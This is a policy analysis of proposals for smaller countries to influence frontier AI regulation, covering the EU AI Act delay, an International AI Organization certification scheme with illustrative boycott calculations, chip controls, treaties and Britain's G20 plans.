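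*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, warned that postponing major parts of the Act would damage the EU's credibility and that other jurisdictions might take different approaches. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, had gone further, pointing to lobbying against the Act and a race between governments to promote AI. If the EU delayed because the rules were hard to implement, other countries can learn from the problems, but if foreign pressure forced the delay, smaller countries could expect worse pressure. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* concluded that public evidence can't settle how much each reason contributed.

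It is hard to find a country that weakened its law because of the EU's delay. Brazil's and Chile's bills were already stuck when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Chile's had lost support at home. The delay can't explain why the bills stalled, though it may have given their opponents another argument.

The effects of the delay to the EU's high-risk rules depend on how a country used EU law. Switzerland relies on EU law reaching beyond the EU, so any protection the Swiss expected from those rules will also arrive late. A country that copied the rules into its own law could keep its original date, but it might lack the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and a small country would struggle to write its own. The Commission requested those standards in May 2023, and European standards bodies were still working on them in 2026.

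South Korea was less exposed to the EU's retreat because it wrote its own threshold and duties. Its Act took effect on time, two months after the Commission proposed the European delay, but without fines. From January 2027 the ministry can start imposing fines or extend the grace period. An extension that cited Europe's delay as a reason would be much better evidence that the EU's retreat weakened a law elsewhere than the evidence from Brazil or Chile.

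## Proposals for rule-taking countries to act together

South Korea can fine a developer only about $20,000, and a developer that dislikes Kenya's rules can leave Kenya and lose little. Twenty such markets acting together would be much harder to ignore, so researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways for rule-taking countries to combine their influence. The proposals range from joint purchasing to a treaty backed by threats of sabotage. One of the most detailed would have an international body judge how well each country regulates AI.

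### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would work like this:

1. A group of governments agrees on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI and sets up the IAIO.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
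3. The IAIO audits the country, checking both the law and the regulator's ability to make companies obey it.
4. Countries that pass refuse to import AI products from countries that fail, including goods made with the help of such AI.
5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
6. In a stricter version, a country must adopt these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

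Trager and colleagues also sketched what the law might contain. Developers would need a licence to operate and another for each large model. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too. As an example of a large model, they gave one trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, though they expected regulators to adjust the figure. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. If Malaysia joined, the Malaysian data centre that trained Heron, the hypothetical Californian model, would have to report the training run to Malaysia's regulator.

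A country with no developers could join easily. If it lacked experts, the International AI Organization (IAIO) could monitor companies on its behalf, though the country would still impose any penalties itself. Countries with frontier developers would have their own regulators inspect companies, so foreign inspectors would stay out. Trager and colleagues thought keeping them out was important because governments may have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets.

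The design combines parts of three existing systems.

| Existing body | How it works | What the IAIO would borrow |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Audits how countries oversee aviation; the United States can ban a country's airlines if its oversight falls short | Judging the regulator, with consequences for every company it regulates |
| International Maritime Organization | Audits flag states; other countries' port inspectors can detain their ships | Leaving enforcement to countries that control access |
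| Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering | Checks whether laws achieve 11 outcomes in practice; publishes black and grey lists | Judging results as well as legal texts |

Trager and colleagues cite encouraging results from civil aviation and efforts against money laundering. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. But aircraft also improved enormously over that period. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though they acknowledge that it is hard to know whether money laundering has declined.

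Aviation also had the advantage of American support. President Roosevelt invited other governments to the 1944 conference that created the aviation body, and 52 of them negotiated its founding treaty in about a month. The United States now helps enforce the standards by banning other countries' airlines. In AI, the United States would be the most important country to audit.

### If the United States refuses

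Suppose ten countries set up the IAIO and the US government refuses an audit. The ten members would then have to stop buying Heron, even if its US maker had followed every standard, because the company cannot get a certificate of its own.

Whether the boycott works depends on what each side loses. Suppose American developers earn $1 billion a year in profit from each member, and certification would cost them $4 billion a year in paperwork and delays. Suppose also each member's economy gains $10 billion a year from using American models instead of the best certified alternative. These figures are invented, but buyers of a useful product often gain more from it than the seller earns.

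| Members boycotting | American developers' lost profit per year | Members' combined loss per year | Would certification be cheaper for the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
| 5 | $5 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| 4 | $4 billion | $40 billion | No, the cost is the same |
| 2 | $2 billion | $20 billion | No |

With all ten members boycotting, American developers have a good reason to ask their government to accept an audit. They could instead ask it to threaten the members with tariffs, which might cost the developers less. The members also lose ten times as much as the developers. Five members could leave without ruining the boycott, and each would save $10 billion a year, so every member would like to be among the first five to leave.

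The stricter version is meant to prevent this. A member that went back to American AI would lose its certificate, and the others would stop buying its AI products. Suppose a member's trade in these products is worth $1.5 billion a year with each of the others. Leaving a group of ten would cost a country $13.5 billion and gain it $10 billion, so it would stay. But if three members left anyway, perhaps after elections, each of the remaining seven would have only six certified partners, worth $9 billion. All seven would then do better by leaving. Trager and colleagues warned of this kind of cascade, which they thought the departure of a few key markets might set off.

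The export ban would put much more pressure on the United States, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. But Taiwan would have to join and then withhold chips from its main protector, which seems very unlikely.

Members of a boycott would lose little by giving up American models if the "frontier premium" were small. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses this term for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap ones. But many of the best cheap models are Chinese, so members would have to do without those too unless China accepted certification.

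The import ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A German carmaker's engineers may use an American coding assistant, and a customs officer can't tell that from inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues suggest ways to mark digital products and trace their origin, but a company that has downloaded and renamed an open-weight model has little reason to keep the marks. Members could make the ban workable by limiting it to AI models and services, but companies elsewhere could then use uncertified AI to make what they export.

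Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health if no less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed bans would probably comply, especially if they followed an international standard. Heron's maker could still object that members could have tested Heron itself instead of banning it because of where it came from.

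If the United States joined, the same system would put strong pressure on havens. El Salvador's agency cannot demand a model's weights or an outside audit, so the country would probably fail certification and lose access to advanced chips. It would have few ways to retaliate. Certification therefore resembles port inspection, which works best against countries that need access to larger markets.

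Belfield proposed a related scheme based only on chips. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips, and a register would give each chip a unique identity so auditors could trace it. He argues that controlling chips should be easier than controlling nuclear supplies. Each sensitive nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But the scheme depends on the United States even more than the IAIO does, because American companies design most of the chips.

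### Treaties, red lines, chip machines and joint purchasing

The other proposals differ in how many countries they need and in how much a country could gain by breaking ranks.

| Proposal | Who must join | Cost to members | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty among middle powers | Enough large economies to withstand retaliation | American or Chinese retaliation | An end to the retaliation, and perhaps a favourable deal |
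| Red lines | The United States and China | Little, for a country without developers | A capability its rivals have given up |
| Withholding chip-making equipment | The few countries that supply each step | Lost exports and possible retaliation | The sales that other suppliers have given up |
| Joint purchasing | A few governments with large contracts | Slower or dearer purchases | A discount or earlier delivery |

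Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, propose the most drastic plan. They want middle powers to sign a binding agreement, without waiting for the United States or China to join, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Otherwise, they argue, middle powers would have to ally with one of the two and hope that it still respects their independence once it has superintelligence. Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan includes threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure.

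The United States could defeat such a coalition by targeting its members individually. It could offer one a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs, as it did with supporters of the shipping carbon rule. The treaty could impose heavy penalties on members that left, but governments would be reluctant to agree to them before knowing how much pressure they would face.

Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed this, none would see a reason to defect, and the treaty would need little enforcement. But a government that expects to keep control of superintelligence would see an enormous advantage in building it, and the treaty would give it a chance to do so without competition. The treaty's prospects therefore depend heavily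 on whether American and Chinese leaders come to share Miotti's view of the danger.

Red lines are narrower proposals that prohibit particular uses or behaviours of AI, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, whatever the benefits. In September 2025 a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly and called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A country without frontier developers gives up almost nothing by signing, but its signature also changes little because it has no such developers to restrict. Red lines also need a way to detect violations, which most of the national prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' survey lack.

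Supporters hope that red lines agreed now will give governments a text to work from when they want to act quickly after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that a crisis could bring about the global coordination that now looks nearly impossible, and recommends preparing for such a crisis. But a crisis could also lead the strongest country to act alone, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

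Some middle powers control things that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could restrict their export without losing sales to a competitor. Elsewhere in the supply chain, where two or three countries make similar products, one country could profit if the others restricted exports. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls controls on ASML's exports an "appealing desperation move" that may not serve Dutch or European economic interests. The controls would also work slowly, because existing factories could keep using the machines they have. They would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, two countries that might otherwise join a coalition.

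Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think a position in the supply chain would be valuable in almost every future they consider. It would be especially valuable if AI advanced quickly and the frontier premium was large, because the United States would then have the most reason to keep the best models for itself. The June cut-off came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

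A country that fears losing access to frontier models will probably use its influence to keep that access. The Netherlands could ask the United States for a guaranteed supply of the models or for safety tests on them, but pressing for both would make each harder to get. Combining the two is easier when the safety request is small, such as a copy of the test results with each new model.

Joint purchasing could work on that scale. Suppose a fraud test in several languages would cost Heron's maker $5 million a year, and a government offers it a contract worth $50 million. The test would cost a tenth of the contract's value, so the company might decline. If ten governments offered similar contracts and accepted the same test, it would cost only a hundredth of their combined value. A government that left the group might get a small discount, but it would have to find another way to check the model.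 Japan's purchasing checklists would be a good starting point.

The main weakness of joint purchasing is that it would work only if the governments were important customers. While computing power is scarce, developers can sell it to someone else. Joint purchasing also would not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates should largely stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through other countries. He doubts this ever worked well and believes it now does harm.

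His main example is the EU AI Act, which he describes as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on what lawmakers thought about AI in 2023. He considers the safety chapter of the Code of Practice an effective exception, but doubts that the EU would enforce it once it became burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government for help and European governments have good reason to fear retaliation. He also questions whether the Act's transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

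He is more dismissive of the global proposals. He argues that the UN has no real power over a major country that objects, and that no American government would let others dictate its AI policy. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what stopping superintelligence from outside would take. But he calls their plan an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thinks members would gain too much by defecting.

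Leicht expects outside pressure to become even less effective. Europe's privacy law succeeded partly because mid-level officials negotiated it before most politicians noticed, and by the time opposition grew, companies had already built systems to comply. Presidents and voters now follow AI, so opposition starts earlier. The US government also watches for foreign rules that affect American technology companies.

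The harm he describes is mostly political. American opponents of regulation can accuse safety advocates of importing European rules, and open plans to constrain the United States through foreign law make Americans more suspicious of any AI treaty. In middle powers, advocates lose credibility when they ask governments to use scarce influence on a global cause. Some have hesitated to support new European data centres or models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race, which makes them look indifferent to Europe's economy.

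Leicht would rather have them help middle powers cope with AI that others develop. These countries may be early targets for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and they can't easily tax American developers if AI displaces their workers. He recommends faster work on defensive technology, better preparation for economic disruption, and national strategies that take rapid AI progress seriously. He thinks stronger middle powers might eventually gain some influence over AI development.

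### What countries can still do

Leicht's argument is strongest against coalitions that rely on threats. A coalition that tried to force the United States to change course would have to accept large losses, and the boycott example suggests that its members would soon look for a way out. But his own essays weaken the claim that middle powers cannot affect development. He writes that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage", though using it would be economically suicidal, and he worries that desperate governments might use it anyway. These countries seem to have some influence, but using it would do too much damage to their economies to be worthwhile for most purposes.

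Leicht's prediction about the EU has not really been tested, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. Anthropic has made worldwide changes to comply with EU rules, which suggests the EU has more influence than Leicht's account allows. But a harder test would be an order that cost an American developer a lot of money, and there is no public sign that the Office has issued one. If it did and then backed down under American pressure, Leicht would be right about the most important part of his prediction.

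Rule-taking countries can take many useful measures without putting pressure on the United States. Many of the national rules that Schwab and colleagues surveyed set no penalty for failing to report an incident, or don't say who should receive a risk assessment. A government can fix both gaps by amending its own rules. It could start with banks and hospitals that use AI, which have to follow its rules regardless of the US position. Their reports would also help with the resilience that Leicht wants, since a country can't prepare for AI-assisted fraud if nobody tells the authorities about it. The survey leaves out defence and national security, so some governments may have made more preparations than it shows.

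Britain might also have its own reasons to regulate developers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that binding rules would be good policy and good politics for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The governing Labour Party promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, when the case for them rested largely on capabilities AI might develop later, which Ritchie thinks it now has. If voters want protection from dangerous models, regulating those models serves the national interest, even if the developers are American. Leicht could reply that American retaliation might still harm those voters more than the rules helped them.

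Other proposals would instead offer the United States something it wants. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton recommends that Britain invest in tools for checking whether countries and companies keep their promises about AI. Rivals that distrust each other would need such tools before they could agree on limits, and Britain could supply the tools as it already supplies testing expertise. Britain would gain influence without making threats, although the tools would be of little use for an arms-control-style agreement until the rivals wanted one.

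Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers bargain harder with the United States. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and leave these countries far behind, but thinks the United States needs them to beat China. It therefore argues that they should help the United States and use that leverage to protect their own position. Like Leicht, Forethought puts national interests first. Its strategy may be bad for safety, though, because the help middle powers can offer would mostly speed up American development.

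### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain is about to try a more diplomatic approach through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. In September 2026, Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

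On 30 November Burnham gave more detail about the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

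The G20 has a major advantage over a coalition of middle powers because the United States and China are already members. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a statement. In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both countries.

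American support looks doubtful. In September 2026 TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that Michael Kratsios, a US technology adviser, had urged the G20 to adopt lighter regulation. The G20 also leaves out several countries that would matter for enforcement. Taiwan, the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore are not members, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU.

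If the G20 can't agree, Britain could work with a smaller group. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relayed a Politico report about a possible "coalition of the willing", and described disagreements and a tight timetable as serious obstacles. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Trager and colleagues also thought starting small could help, because countries outside a working group might prefer a broad agreement they could help write.

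That coalition is still a plan. Apart from the EU's members, who already had common institutions and a shared market to enforce their law, no group of rule-taking countries is publicly known to have made a joint, binding commitment to regulate frontier developers. The closest groups outside the EU are the international testing network, whose guidance is voluntary, and the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns security rather than model testing.

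Britain would also be asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed at home. It plans to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare British companies national rules that would soon be replaced. But Trager and colleagues assumed that leading countries would regulate at home first and then align their rules. Britain could at least require developers to report serious incidents to its AI Security Institute before the summit, which would give other governments a working rule to copy instead of a principle.
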